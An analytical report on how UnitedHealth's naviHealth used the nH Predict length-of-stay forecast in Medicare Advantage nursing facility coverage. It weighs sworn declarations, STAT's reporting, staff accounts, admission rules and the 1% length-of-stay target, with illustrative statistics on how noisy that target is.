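UnitedHealth has not published how many cases its case managers refer to doctors, so its staffing figures don't show whether the reviews are careful or hasty. The referral rates used here are invented for illustration. If each of the 1,500 case managers on continued stays refers one case a day, and each of the 460 or so on prior authorization refers two, the doctors receive about 2,400 cases a day. That is about 20 for each full-time medical director, or 24 minutes per case in an eight-hour day, which is enough time to read a therapist's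 notes properly. If the case managers refer three times as many, the doctor has eight minutes per case.

### "Without relying on nH Predict"

The claim that the doctors don't rely on the forecast has weaker support than the claim that doctors make the decisions. The lawyers make the first claim in their own words, citing a paragraph of Druga's declaration. Druga swore to something close, that naviHealth does not use nH Predict or its reports to deny care and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria. But Druga did not say whether the doctors can see the report while reviewing a case, or whether naviHealth tells them to ignore it. Vogler, who manages the medical directors during their training and would presumably know, did not mention nH Predict.

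The gap is wider for admissions. The lawyers, again citing Druga, wrote that no medical director had ever relied on the tool to refuse a request for prior authorization. The paragraph they cite contains no such statement. Druga swore there that, going back to 2019, the workflow had reviewers run an nH Predict report when referring a request to a medical director, and that naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023.

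On that evidence, naviHealth was producing a forecast just before a doctor decided whether to approve the admission. The doctors may have ignored it, or the report may have been meant for the facility in case the doctor approved the admission. Still, including the report in the referral is odd if the doctor had no use for it, and the company does not explain this in its filing.

Druga's general denial is also in the present tense. The declaration dates from February 2026, but the named plaintiffs' disputes date from 2022 to March 2024. Druga probably meant the denial to cover those years, and the lawyers write in their brief that the company did not use the tool to supplant physicians. But neither manager said under oath what the doctors who reviewed continued stays relied on in 2022.

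A naviHealth medical director cited the forecast when reviewing Frances Walter's stay, so at least one naviHealth doctor used it. Walter was in another insurer's plan, so the case doesn't directly contradict what the company says about UnitedHealthcare's members, but it makes a blanket assurance harder to accept without records.

Druga gave no reason for dropping the prior authorization reports in May 2023. STAT had published its first article in March, CMS had issued new rules in April, and the Senate subcommittee held its hearing on 17 May. The company would have had good reason to stop then if its doctors had relied on the reports, but also if they had never looked at them and it wanted the accusations to end.

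UnitedHealthcare refused nursing facility admission for two of the plaintiffs, William Hull on 24 July 2023 and Darlene Buckner on 15 November 2023, according to the company's September 2026 answer. If reviewers had stopped running nH Predict reports by those dates, the model had no part in either refusal.

### Making a denial and prompting one

A doctor makes a denial by deciding that coverage will end. A forecast prompts a denial if the patient would not otherwise have received it on that date. UnitedHealth's statements are nearly all about who makes denials, but its own description of the work allows for the possibility that forecasts prompt them.

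Suppose a case manager would normally check a patient on days 10, 20 and 30, but moves the second check to day 15 because of a forecast of 16.6 days. The patient's condition is borderline, so the case goes to a doctor, who decides that daily skilled care is no longer necessary. With two days' notice, payment ends on day 17. Without the forecast, the second check would have been on day 20, and payment would have lasted until at least day 22. The doctor applied the correct test and never saw the forecast, but the patient still lost at least five days of coverage because of the forecast.

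A forecast can also lengthen a stay, since a patient with a 40-day forecast may avoid an early check that would have ended the stay. Whether the forecasts shorten stays overall depends on what dates case managers would choose without them, which nobody outside naviHealth knows.

UnitedHealth Group's lawyers compare these checks to the assessments that Medicare requires of nursing facilities. The comparison supports periodic checks but gives little support for scheduling them by forecast, because the regulation they cite requires the first assessment by the eighth day and leaves later ones to the facility's judgment about changes in the patient's needs.

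The forecast could also influence which cases reach a doctor. Case managers are supposed to refer a case when they can't establish that the patient still qualifies, which takes judgment. The same therapy notes may look less convincing on day 17 to a case manager who has read that similar patients left after 16.6 days. Former employees told STAT that supervisors measured stays against the forecast, which would give case managers another reason to refer.

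How a case manager refers a case probably matters too, because a busy doctor may well treat an open question differently from a colleague's recommendation to stop paying. Druga describes referrals as cases that the case manager couldn't resolve, but *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* says that case managers recommend issuing the notice of non-coverage.

UnitedHealth can reasonably reply that there is nothing wrong with prompting a review if the doctor's decision is correct. A patient who no longer needs daily skilled care on day 15 isn't entitled to five more days just because nobody would otherwise have checked. Similarly, tax authorities use computers to choose which returns to audit, but the computers don't set the tax.

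But the reply depends on the doctors being right. If, hypothetically, they wrongly end coverage in one of every ten referrals, 1,000 referrals produce 100 wrongful denials and 1,500 produce 150. Sending them more borderline cases then does harm, even if they know nothing about nH Predict. A nursing facility patient may also have to choose within days between leaving and paying, whereas an audited taxpayer can usually stay home during the dispute.

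The distinction between making a denial and prompting one has already mattered in the lawsuit. The company's lawyers objected to producing performance measures for case managers, arguing that case managers don't deny coverage, so their measures couldn't show that doctors relied on the tool. That argument is reasonable unless the forecast influences denials through the case managers. If it does, their measures are among the best evidence available. Elkins ordered the company to produce evaluation and discipline records for both case managers and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The order leaves for later in the lawsuit whether naviHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

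### Records that would test the account

The most direct way to test whether medical directors rely on the forecast is to read their review forms. The company's lawyers have filed one such form under seal, from the plaintiff Frank Perry's case. If none of a random sample of 400 forms for denied stays mentioned the predicted days, that would show with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all such forms do. If a third of the sample cited the forecast, the sworn account would be wrong. The company says it offered the plaintiffs a statistically valid random sample of patients' records and never got an answer.

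Forms that don't mention the model's prediction would not be conclusive, because a doctor can read the prediction without writing it down. Someone would also have to establish what the doctors had on their screens. The training materials and the doctors' testimony should help with that.

Testing whether the forecast prompted denials requires different records: each patient's forecast, the dates of the checks and any referral, and the doctor's decision. The most useful comparison would be of patients whose facility notes looked alike but whose forecasts differed. If patients with shorter forecasts had earlier checks and lost coverage sooner, the forecast was prompting denials. If they had earlier checks but lost coverage at about the same time as the others, the evidence would support the company's description of the forecast as a scheduling aid.

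Documents about the tool's purpose would also help. Elkins ordered the company to produce records of nH Predict's development goals and expected benefits, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers any review of the tool by UnitedHealth Group's Artificial Intelligence Review Board. The deadline moved from 30 March to 29 April 2026, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The company did not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. Their absence matters a great deal for judging the forecast's accuracy, but much less for this dispute over how people used the result.

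The company stopped running the reports for admissions in May 2023, which created something close to an experiment. If the doctors had been ignoring the reports, they should have kept refusing about the same share of the requests referred to them, so a sudden fall would suggest that the reports had mattered. The comparison would work best for the second half of 2023, because new federal rules on coverage decisions took effect in January 2024. Even in that period, bad publicity from spring 2023 might have made the doctors more lenient. naviHealth should have the monthly figures. The same comparison can't be made for continued stays, because case managers still use the forecast.

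## Refused extensions and admission limits: what staff told STAT

Some of the nurses and therapists who reviewed patients for naviHealth describe the work quite differently from the managers who swore declarations about it. They spoke to Ross and Herman at STAT, who used their accounts in three stories in 2023. The 11 July story is about patients already in nursing facilities, whose case managers tried to keep them there past the predicted stay. The November story is mainly about the 1% target. The 28 December story is about patients still in hospital, and internal rules that made it harder for some of them to enter a nursing facility. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series has the full text of all three.

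### Extensions past the predicted stay

UnitedHealth Group says that case managers can authorize more days without asking anyone, and that only a denial needs a doctor. Ross and Herman describe case managers as having less authority. They gather the records, run nH Predict and then either argue for more care or recommend a denial, but a medical director makes the final decision either way.

Staff complaints from 2021 fit STAT's version better. Case managers in at least two states noticed that patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave were losing coverage anyway. If the case managers could have authorized the extra days themselves, no doctor would have had the chance to refuse them. But some other rule may have sent these cases to a doctor. Case managers may also have gained authority since 2021, as the company's declaration describes current practice.

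Ross and Herman obtained a chain of internal messages about the refusals. "It's still happening," one employee wrote. Another had argued twice for a patient on intravenous treatment and lost both times. Two patients discussed in the messages needed more days of intravenous antibiotics after their forecast discharge dates.

CMS classes intravenous treatment as skilled care, but coverage also depends on whether the patient could practically get the treatment somewhere else, and some people take intravenous antibiotics at home. Such cases are therefore a little less clear than one employee suggested in calling them "pretty clear cut-and-dried". Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, told STAT that nobody could tell whether the denials broke Medicare law without knowing the details, though the center had helped people win similar appeals. In one case that STAT reviewed, the family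 didn't feel able to give the drug at home, which makes that denial much harder to defend.

LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, gave the Senate subcommittee a similar example. nH Predict forecast a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past the forecast, and the plan did not cover the remaining days. LeadingAge had an interest in the matter because nursing homes lose income when stays end early. Still, a forecast can add little in such a case, because the prescription already gives the date on which treatment will end.

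When employees asked why one medical director kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could and said that a process handling so many complicated cases would inevitably produce some poor decisions.

Ross and Herman conclude that the doctors deferred to the algorithm. The supervisor's reply supports a slightly different explanation, that one doctor was working too fast to read the notes. A doctor in a hurry might well fall back on the predicted date, but the messages that STAT quotes don't show this doctor doing so. Either explanation weakens the company's claim that every denial follows an individualized review, but only Ross and Herman's conflicts with its claim that doctors don't rely on nH Predict.

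A senior clinical manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was not aware of complaints about patients on intravenous antibiotics, or about a doctor who did not read the case managers' reports. The manager said the company trains its doctors to read everything in a patient's file. At least one supervisor clearly knew about the complaints. The supervisor may never have passed them on, since the company has so many case managers, but that would also be a problem if the company relies on supervisors to learn about careless reviews.

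It is much harder to establish how often medical directors refused extensions. The three former case managers STAT interviewed for its November story said most of their requests failed. One of them, Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist naviHealth had dismissed that spring, described a 78-year-old man who was refused an extension after knee surgery although he could not yet climb the stairs at his home. She conceded that Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for him.

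### What changed after Optum bought the company

Three former employees dated the conflict to Optum's purchase in May 2020. naviHealth then hired many more clinical staff, and Optum standardized their training and their answers to coverage questions. Any company growing that fast would probably do the same. The former staff objected to the content of the standards, which they said often favored the cheapest type of care and, for patients already in a facility, discharge on the projected date. Managers questioned employees who tried to extend a stay past that date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

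Few of the staff blamed the model. Several told Ross and Herman that it helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs, and one former case manager supported it because it aimed to get people home sooner. Staff also described the model more fully than STAT's first article had. Its inputs include a patient's additional medical problems, and naviHealth ran it in the hospital and again when the patient reached the nursing facility. The forecast could therefore account for other illnesses known on arrival, but not for a fall or an infection the week after.

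STAT's reporting conflicts most sharply with the company's account on how review dates were set. Druga swore that case managers set them by their own clinical judgment. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth directed case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected. If so, the forecast did prompt denials, because it determined when a doctor would be asked to consider one.

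A training document that naviHealth updated soon after the purchase is firmer evidence than anyone's recollection. It gave case managers answers to use when a nursing home resisted a discharge. One made the legitimate point that, under Medicare's rules, a feeding tube had to supply at least 26% of a patient's daily calories to count as skilled care. But if a nurse argued that the patient was not safe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the projection came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients across the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

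The question treats the forecast as a reason to end the stay and leaves the nursing home to rebut it. Medicare's test doesn't require patients who differ from the average to justify the difference. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the document wasn't meant as absolute and that its purpose was to draw out evidence for continuing the stay. It could have worked that way at a well-staffed facility that kept good notes. Even so, nH Predict was being used to argue about coverage, which the company omits when it describes the tool as a planning guide.

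According to another training document, case managers were to discuss the forecast with the patient and the facility on the first visit, and again 24 to 48 hours before issuing a denial. The second conversation implies that case managers usually expected a denial a day or two before issuing it. Perhaps experienced therapists can simply tell when a patient no longer qualifies. It would be more worrying if they expected the denial because the report already listed a discharge date.

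The former employees are probably right that managers grew stricter, but it is less certain that Optum caused the change. Optum bought naviHealth early in the pandemic, shortly before UnitedHealthcare's members seem to have moved to naviHealth nationally, so a rapidly growing workforce might have become more rule-bound under any owner. There was also some reliance on the forecast before the purchase. A naviHealth doctor cited it when reviewing Frances Walter's stay in June 2019, almost a year before Optum bought the company.

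### Rules on who could enter a nursing facility

The December story concerns prior authorization, which a naviHealth nurse or therapist can normally grant without a doctor. Internal documents that STAT obtained listed types of patient whom the nurse or therapist could not approve, however strong the case looked:

- most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home
- people with dementia or another cognitive impairment that affected their "participation or benefit from daily skilled therapy"
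- people transferring from a long-term acute care hospital
- people with wounds, including wounds that exposed bone

naviHealth later made exceptions for some permanent residents, such as those with a new feeding tube or on intravenous antibiotics, but staff said that few patients qualified.

These rules required a doctor's agreement for requests that a nurse could otherwise have granted, but did not themselves require denial. One current and one former employee told STAT that the doctors almost always refused requests from permanent nursing home residents, and that denial was by far the most common result for the other groups. naviHealth rejected this account, saying that it sent these patients' requests to doctors because their cases were more complex, and that it did not know its denial rates.

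UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it initially refused 12.6% of all requests for nursing facility admission in 2022. If the rules were already in force that year and doctors refused nearly every patient referred to them under the rules, those patients made up at most about one in eight requests. That seems low for rules that cover wounds, cognitive impairment and long-term residence in a population of this age. So staff probably overstated how often doctors refused these patients overall, although their description could be accurate for permanent residents, the group about which they were most definite.

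nH Predict had no part in these rules. The forecast is a calculation about one patient, while the rules were a list that somebody at the company wrote in advance, and a clerk with a sheet of paper could have applied them. Under the list, a woman who broke her hip while living in an apartment could get a nurse's approval, while a woman with the same fracture who lived in a nursing home had to wait for a doctor. As McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, remarked, the practice "didn't require any special technology". Forbidding insurers to use predictive software would not have touched it.

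STAT's sources said that naviHealth also used the algorithm to screen requests for admission until the summer of 2023. At the time, the company would only repeat that the tool did not make coverage decisions. Druga later confirmed under oath that until May 2023, reviewers had run the algorithm's reports when referring requests to doctors. The sources were right that the practice existed and roughly right about when it ended, but whether it amounted to "screening" is still in dispute.

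The list stayed in use for several months after the reports. On 8 November 2023, managers told reviewers that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters" and could use more discretion. The current employee recalled thinking, "You tied our hands so tight", and said the company was now "just giving us freedom to approve stuff". Nurses and therapists could approve permanent nursing home residents who met Medicare's criteria according to InterQual, a separate software tool from a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2022.

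naviHealth confirmed the change and denied that federal scrutiny had prompted it. Its explanation was that an internal review had found that nurses and therapists could handle more of these cases. That may be true, but it sits awkwardly beside the claim that the same cases had needed a doctor's expertise. The timing is suggestive as well. CMS had told insurers in October that it would begin discussing compliance with them in November and start audits in January, when its new rules on coverage decisions took effect. The lawsuit can't have been the cause, because the families sued six days after the change.

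Peter Thomas, a lawyer who contests denials for rehabilitation hospitals and their patients, told STAT that the rules were "completely inconsistent" with Medicare's requirement to judge each patient individually. naviHealth could answer that the list decided only who would judge each case, and that a doctor's review normally protects the patient. That answer holds if the doctors looked at each case afresh. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said naviHealth's doctors typically had little information when he called about his patients. He also said he often talked them into approving rehabilitation hospital care, so they were at least open to persuasion by a doctor who had the time.

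The withdrawal also complicates any comparison of refusals before and after May 2023, when the nH Predict reports stopped, because the mix of patients reaching the doctors changed after 8 November. That leaves only about five months in which the change in patients doesn't affect the comparison. UnitedHealthcare refused the plaintiff William Hull within that period, while the list was still in force, but nothing public shows whether he was in one of the list's categories.

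Complaints about admissions have continued. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about its refusals of post-acute care. The subcommittee noted that large insurers had claimed to be easing the burden of prior authorization.

### STAT's sources and method

Herman told health care podcast host Weissmann (2024), in *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, that the series began when a source who ran nursing homes complained in November 2022 about payment denials and an algorithm that allowed only 17 days. The reporters then read hundreds of public comments on proposed Medicare rules, where naviHealth's name kept coming up, and contacted the commenters.

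STAT's reporters had no sources inside naviHealth when they published their first story in March 2023. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that advises reporters, they followed an editor's suggestion and put a box under the story asking readers about their experience of Medicare Advantage denials. Hundreds replied, including the reporters' first internal source. The reporters also messaged current and former employees on LinkedIn but got far fewer replies.

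Across the three stories that use staff accounts, Ross and Herman describe at least six current or former employees and at most about eleven, since the same person may appear more than once. naviHealth now has about 2,300 clinicians, and people who write to reporters in response to a critical article are likely to be unhappy with the company. The accounts can show that a practice existed somewhere in the company, but not how many case managers saw extensions refused or how many thought the refusals were wrong.

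Only Lynch let STAT print her name. The others understandably feared for their careers or feared being sued, so outsiders can't check what jobs they held or why they left. It counts in their favor that their accounts differed and that several defended the algorithm. STAT's Goldsmith Awards entry for *Denied by AI* calls the algorithm "flawed", a stronger judgment than these employees made.

The documents are stronger evidence, because a genuine copy of a rule proves the rule existed, however few people passed it on. According to Weissmann, employees gave the reporters internal memos, emails and training materials. STAT quotes phrases from them and describes the rest. Without the full text, a reader can't tell when naviHealth introduced the admission list, whether it applied to every insurer that used the company, or whether any instruction told doctors how to decide the cases they received.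 STAT said it was unclear whether the list had affected a Humana member whose case it described.

No one else has published them either. The Senate subcommittee's staff, who reviewed more than 280,000 pages from three insurers, found their own evidence on the use of nH Predict before admission. In presentation notes from January 2022, the case manager runs the tool to determine the "optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare disputes that reading of the notes. The staff's report does not independently confirm the further claim that the tool helped determine whether patients were admitted at all, because it cites STAT's December story for that claim. The Minnesota lawsuit may not help much with the admission list either. By February 2026, UnitedHealth Group had agreed to search the files of people including the doctors who decided the plaintiffs' continued stays and the staff who trained others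 for such reviews, and the company argues that anything unrelated to nH Predict is outside the case.

The best check on STAT's reporting is what the company has conceded. According to The Journalist's Resource, STAT says the companies acknowledged that its reporting was true, although they never let an executive speak on the record. That acknowledgment can't cover everything, because UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool, or encourage staff to use it, to deny care. UnitedHealth did confirm that certain patients' cases had to go to a doctor and that it lifted this restriction in November 2023. It later confirmed that reviewers had run forecasts for admissions. It has not confirmed that medical directors overrode case managers because of the predicted date. The public evidence for that is still a few messages and the recollections of people who mostly no longer work there.

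## The 1% target and the dismissal of staff who missed it

Case managers told STAT that doctors refused most of their requests for extra days. They also had a personal reason not to make such requests, because naviHealth measured how far their patients' stays exceeded the predicted lengths and set the limit for 2023 at 1%. Ross and Herman reported this on 14 November 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with three former case managers, all licensed therapists.

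### The goals for 2022 and 2023

The 1% target appeared in two documents. One, a case manager's performance goals for 2023, listed a duty to "ensure appropriate utilization" ("utilization" is the industry's term for how much care patients use) by keeping a variance of "<1% overall" from the length of stay that nH Predict estimated. The same case manager's goal for 2022 was less than 3%. The other document was a presentation that a larger group of employees received in 2023.

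AHCJ gives both percentages, and Weissmann repeated them on his podcast, but both accounts come from STAT's reporting. Better confirmation came from a naviHealth spokesperson, who explained to STAT how the company used the 1% target and did not deny that it existed.

Ross and Herman don't say who chose either number. They write that naviHealth tightened its goals under Patrick Conway, Medicare's top clinician during the Obama administration. Optum hired Conway in early 2020 to run the business unit that oversees naviHealth. He favored "lean management", a method from Toyota's factories that aims to improve quality and productivity by cutting work of little value. In a podcast on naviHealth's website, he argued that patients would generally rather be at home. UnitedHealth declined STAT's requests to interview him. His position makes him answerable for the goal, but STAT published no evidence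 that he set it personally.

In a 2022 paper, Conway and colleagues from Optum reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on the average episode of care. If much of that came from shorter stays, letting patients stay longer than forecast would have reduced the savings, which may explain why overruns of a few percent mattered to the company.

### Monthly figures and appeals

The presentation showed the case managers' monthly results against the 1% goal, the average number of patients they handled each day, and the share they spoke to in person instead of by phone. The group met the goal early in 2023, but its figures rose above the limit in the summer.

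Appeals may have contributed to the rise. Patients who appeal typically stay several days longer. According to data from early 2023 that a supervisor showed case managers, appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays. Amber Lynch, the former case manager whom STAT named, said the company also counted appeals for each employee and recalled a supervisor telling her, "Your appeals are high. We expect some appeals, but not this much."

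Managers wanted case managers to ask patients why they had appealed. One former case manager thought such a call would be "almost like a threat". naviHealth's spokesperson said the company wasn't trying to intimidate anyone and might ask in order to learn about unresolved problems and improve its service.

A former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request updated medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could restart its review. She said a new denial almost always followed. The spokesperson replied that repeated denials can have ordinary causes. For example, a patient may now have the wheelchair ramp they needed to go home, or the company may disagree with the outside reviewer.

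A fresh review is legitimate in principle because patients' conditions change, but it's harder to believe that they nearly always change enough within three or four days. STAT doesn't establish whether days won on appeal counted toward the case manager's total. If they did, a quick second review would also have helped the case manager meet the 1% target.

### Amber Lynch's dismissal

naviHealth fired Lynch in the spring of 2023. By her own account, it did so because she had failed to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and had missed deadlines for filing documentation. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve. She said her daily load of patients had caused her to fall behind.

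Lynch told STAT that supervisors held her to less than 3% and, by the end, to less than 1%. She called the lower figure "insane" because it made no allowance for a patient who caught pneumonia or COVID-19.

Lynch's account doesn't show that naviHealth would have fired her over the target alone. The two complaints may have had the same cause, since an overloaded case manager files late and has less time to arrange the equipment and home care that let patients leave on schedule. The 1% target was for 2023 and Lynch was gone by the end of that spring, so her managers could have judged her by it for only a few months. Much of the record behind her performance plan may well date from 2022, when the limit was 3%.

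STAT's story includes no company comment on Lynch's case. UnitedHealth said of its employee reviews in general that it considered "a wide variety of factors" and did not base them solely on adherence to the projected stay. That fits Lynch's account of two grounds for her dismissal, and "solely" implies that adherence was one of the factors.

Lynch is the only dismissed employee whom Ross and Herman describe. Former employees told them that missing the target could lead to discipline, including dismissal, but the story doesn't give the two anonymous case managers' reasons for leaving. The public evidence is therefore one dismissal, partly over the target, and a reported fear of other dismissals.

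The lawsuit has not added to the evidence so far. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs allege that the company disciplines and fires employees who depart from the forecast. They cite STAT for this in one paragraph and plead it "upon information and belief" in another, a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but can't yet prove. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel*, their lawyers wrote that naviHealth evaluates case managers "directly on their adherence to nH Predict's outputs". They cited no document for that and had probably not seen the performance measures, since the motion asked the court to make the company hand them over.

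It may be hard to find out how many people lost their jobs this way. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth Group, swore in February 2026 that personnel files generally record a departure under a standard code, such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", without further explanation. Managers' notes are not part of the files. A formal performance plan like Lynch's is more likely to have left a written record, though Karger didn't address that.

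### What the 1% measured

The 1% target applied to the total days that a case manager's patients stayed. Ross and Herman explain that if the algorithm allotted 100 days to ten patients, those ten could together stay no more than 101 days. A case manager could meet that goal without any patient leaving on the predicted date. If the forecast for each was ten days, five patients who stayed five days and five who stayed 15 would use exactly 100. Short descriptions of the target suggest that each patient had to leave within 1% of the predicted days, which would have been impossible to manage because 1% of a 17-day forecast is about four hours.

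Herman blurred this distinction when he told Weissmann that if the algorithm forecast 17 days, "you better not really go outside of that". The documents support only the limit on the total.

Former case managers said supervisors pressed them about individual patients, not only about averages. When a patient stayed past the predicted date, they said, supervisors asked what they could have done differently. Lynch's manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had trained the 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery to "butt bump" up and down his stairs. The home's rehabilitation director told her that he was not safe on the stairs and that the staff would not teach him to do it.

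It is also unclear whether the goal covered stays shorter than predicted as well as longer ones. "Variance" normally means a difference in either direction, and so does STAT's summary phrase "within 1%". But Ross and Herman explained the goal as a ceiling of 101 days for every 100 predicted, and Weissmann explained the 2022 goal as a ceiling of 103. A ceiling is more likely, because naviHealth listed the goal under appropriate use of care and none of the former employees described having to explain why a patient had left too early. This is not certain, since the company has not published the formula.

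The strictness of the targets also depends on how naviHealth counted very short stays. The 2023 document specified that the total included "short stays", meaning patients who quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20-day forecast, and five return to hospital after four days. The 2023 goal allows 2,020 days in total. The five use 20, which leaves about 21.1 days for each of the others. If the 2022 goal excluded short stays, the other 95 patients could use 3% more than their 1,900 predicted days, or 20.6 days each.

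With those invented numbers, the 1% goal would have been slightly easier to meet than the 3% goal. The change felt stricter to Lynch, and it was stricter if naviHealth counted short stays in both years, as it may have. But the two percentages alone don't show how much stricter the company became.

Because short stays counted toward the target, a patient who returned to hospital on day 4 of a 20-day forecast gave the case manager 16 spare days to use on other patients. naviHealth promoted its services partly by promising fewer readmissions and may well have tracked them separately, but STAT does not list readmissions among the measures in the presentation.

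### How often a case manager would pass by chance

Even with a good forecast, luck would largely decide whether one case manager met a 1% goal. naviHealth has not published how accurate its forecasts are, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that nH Predict is right on average, that its forecasts average 20 days, and that the typical error (the standard deviation) is 10 days. Roughly two-thirds of patients would then leave within ten days of their forecast date. One percent of 20 days is 0.2 days, or just under five hours.

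Now suppose that 100 of a case manager's patients finish their stays, and that the case manager has no influence over when they leave. Some stay longer than predicted and some leave sooner, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error of an average is the typical error of one stay divided by the square root of the number of stays:

10 ÷ √100 = 1 day

The goal allows 0.2 days, a fifth of that. If the errors in such averages follow a bell curve, the average will be within 0.2 days of the forecast only about 16% of the time. If the goal limits only overruns, the case manager will pass about 58% of the time, because the average will fall below the forecast half the time and exceed it by no more than 0.2 days another 8% of the time.

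For the average to fall within 0.2 days of its expected value 95% of the time, its standard error must be 0.2 ÷ 1.96, or 0.102 days. If the standard deviation of individual stays is 10 days, that requires (10 ÷ 0.102)², or about 9,600, stays.

Ross and Herman watched a case manager who had 27 patients and had recently had 40 in one week. With 27 patients at a time and an average stay of 20 days, a case manager finishes about 490 stays a year and would need nearly 20 years to reach 9,600.

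| Finished stays | Within 1% either way | No more than 1% over | No more than 3% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (about a month) | 10% | 55% | 65% |
| 100 | 16% | 58% | 73% |
| 490 (about a year) | 34% | 67% | 91% |
| 9,600 | 95% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |

If the goal was a ceiling, a case manager who let every patient leave when ready would miss the 1% goal in about one year out of three. Under a 3% ceiling, the same person would miss in about one year out of eleven. Whether they met the goal in any given month would be close to a coin toss.

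These chances don't depend heavily on the assumed error. If the typical error were five days instead of ten, the chance of keeping under the 1% ceiling over 100 stays would rise only from 58% to 66%.

These estimates depend much more on the assumption that the forecasts are right on average. A case manager whose patients' forecasts averaged one day too short would meet the 1% target in about one year out of 25, while one whose forecasts averaged one day too long would almost never miss it. Such differences could easily arise, because one case manager may cover a facility where many patients live alone and another a facility where most have a spouse at home. The target would then mostly reflect which case managers had patients whose stays the model underestimated.

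To be 95% sure of staying under the 1% ceiling over a year, a case manager would have to bring the average stay to about half a day below the forecast, which comes to about 265 days over 490 patients. Better planning, such as ordering a hospital bed for the home a week earlier, might save some of those days. The case manager can't do much about how fast people heal, so the rest would have to come from earlier discharges. That would mean, for example, discharging about one day earlier each patient who would otherwise have overrun, or discharging 27 patients ten days earlier each.

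Case managers could, in theory, also meet the target by making patients look sicker to get longer forecasts. They enter the answers that nH Predict uses, including how much help the patient needs with eating or getting to the toilet. STAT does not report anyone doing this.

naviHealth's spokesperson said the 1% target was "based on company-wide data". For the company as a whole, the figure makes good sense. Over 100,000 stays, the typical error of the average in this example would be about 0.03 days, and an overrun of 1% would be a real sign that the forecasts were wrong or that stays were getting longer. But naviHealth also put the number in an individual case manager's goals, where it is mostly noise.

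### How an estimate becomes a limit

The target could have much the same effect as a rule requiring case managers to end coverage on the predicted day, though the documents STAT quotes contain no such rule.

A case manager whose 27 patients have forecasts totaling 540 days would have an allowance of 5.4 days under the 1% target. Suppose one patient develops an infection and needs eight more days of daily skilled care, which Medicare's rules clearly cover. The case manager would then be 2.6 days over the allowance and could recover them only if other patients left earlier than forecast. An extra day that Medicare requires counts the same as one caused by a forgotten phone call, and the supervisor decides whether to take the reason into account.

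Each Medicare patient is entitled to the days that he or she qualifies for, however many other patients use. Spreading a fixed number of days across 27 patients conflicts with that entitlement, though it might seem fair and might even lead a case manager to end an easy case promptly to leave room for a harder one.

Case managers must either authorize more days or refer the case to a doctor, and many cases could reasonably go either way. With a limit on overruns, authorizing more days counts against the case manager's figure, while a referral may end the stay and leaves the responsibility with the doctor. The patient might appeal, and supervisors counted appeals too, so the incentive isn't entirely one-sided. Still, the target probably increases referrals of borderline cases, even if every case manager is honest and follows every written instruction.

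The target could also affect what case managers argue for. Ross and Herman suggest that some did not dare to ask for extensions. Counting how often doctors overruled case managers would miss the requests that were never made, and so understate the target's effect. If requests fell after 2020, it would be impossible to tell from the refusals alone whether patients needed less or staff had learned not to ask.

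One former employee said that after Optum took over, the algorithm became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". Michelle Freed, whose mother had a UnitedHealth plan, recalled a naviHealth case manager telling her, "You have to stay in your lane or else." This is a second-hand account of a heated call, and the case manager may have meant Medicare's rules rather than a target. But it has some value because Freed was not among the small group of former employees who spoke to STAT.

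The workload probably strengthened the effect. The case manager with 27 patients told STAT it was impossible to process everything correctly and call everyone. Accepting a predicted date can take seconds, while arguing against it requires reading the therapy notes and calling the facility.

### The case for the target

Managing averages is ordinary practice in health care. Because Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for most admissions, hospital managers commonly compare their average stays with a benchmark. An insurer whose contractor has about 1,500 people authorizing nursing facility days needs some way to notice a case manager whose patients always stay much longer than similar patients elsewhere. Some overruns are the case manager's fault. If a patient waits an extra week because nobody arranged a ramp, the delay is bad for both the patient and the insurer, and it will show up in a measure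 of overruns.

A target based on an average also allows for exceptions. If the forecasts are right on average, many patients go home sooner than predicted without any pressure, and their unused days offset other patients' longer stays. With ten patients and 100 predicted days, one patient could stay 30 days as long as the other nine averaged just under eight days.

naviHealth's spokesperson said that when a case manager missed the target, supervisors looked more closely at the possible reasons. According to the spokesperson, the company did not apply the target to an individual patient's care or use it in isolation to judge an employee. That would be a sensible way to treat such a noisy figure. The group's results in 2023 give this some support, because they went above the limit in the summer and STAT reports no wave of dismissals afterwards. The former case managers describe supervisors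 who were fixed on the number. Both accounts could be true of different supervisors, and STAT's three witnesses are too few to show which kind was typical.

UnitedHealth's main defense is that the goal did not bind the doctors. The company told STAT that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". In 2026, UnitedHealth Group's lawyers used a version of this argument to resist producing case managers' performance and disciplinary records. They cited a 2021 ruling by the same federal court in a case against the railroad BNSF. The plaintiff had argued that bad reviews pushed employees into improper conduct to improve their figures, and the court found the theory "too remote and speculative" to justify opening personnel files.

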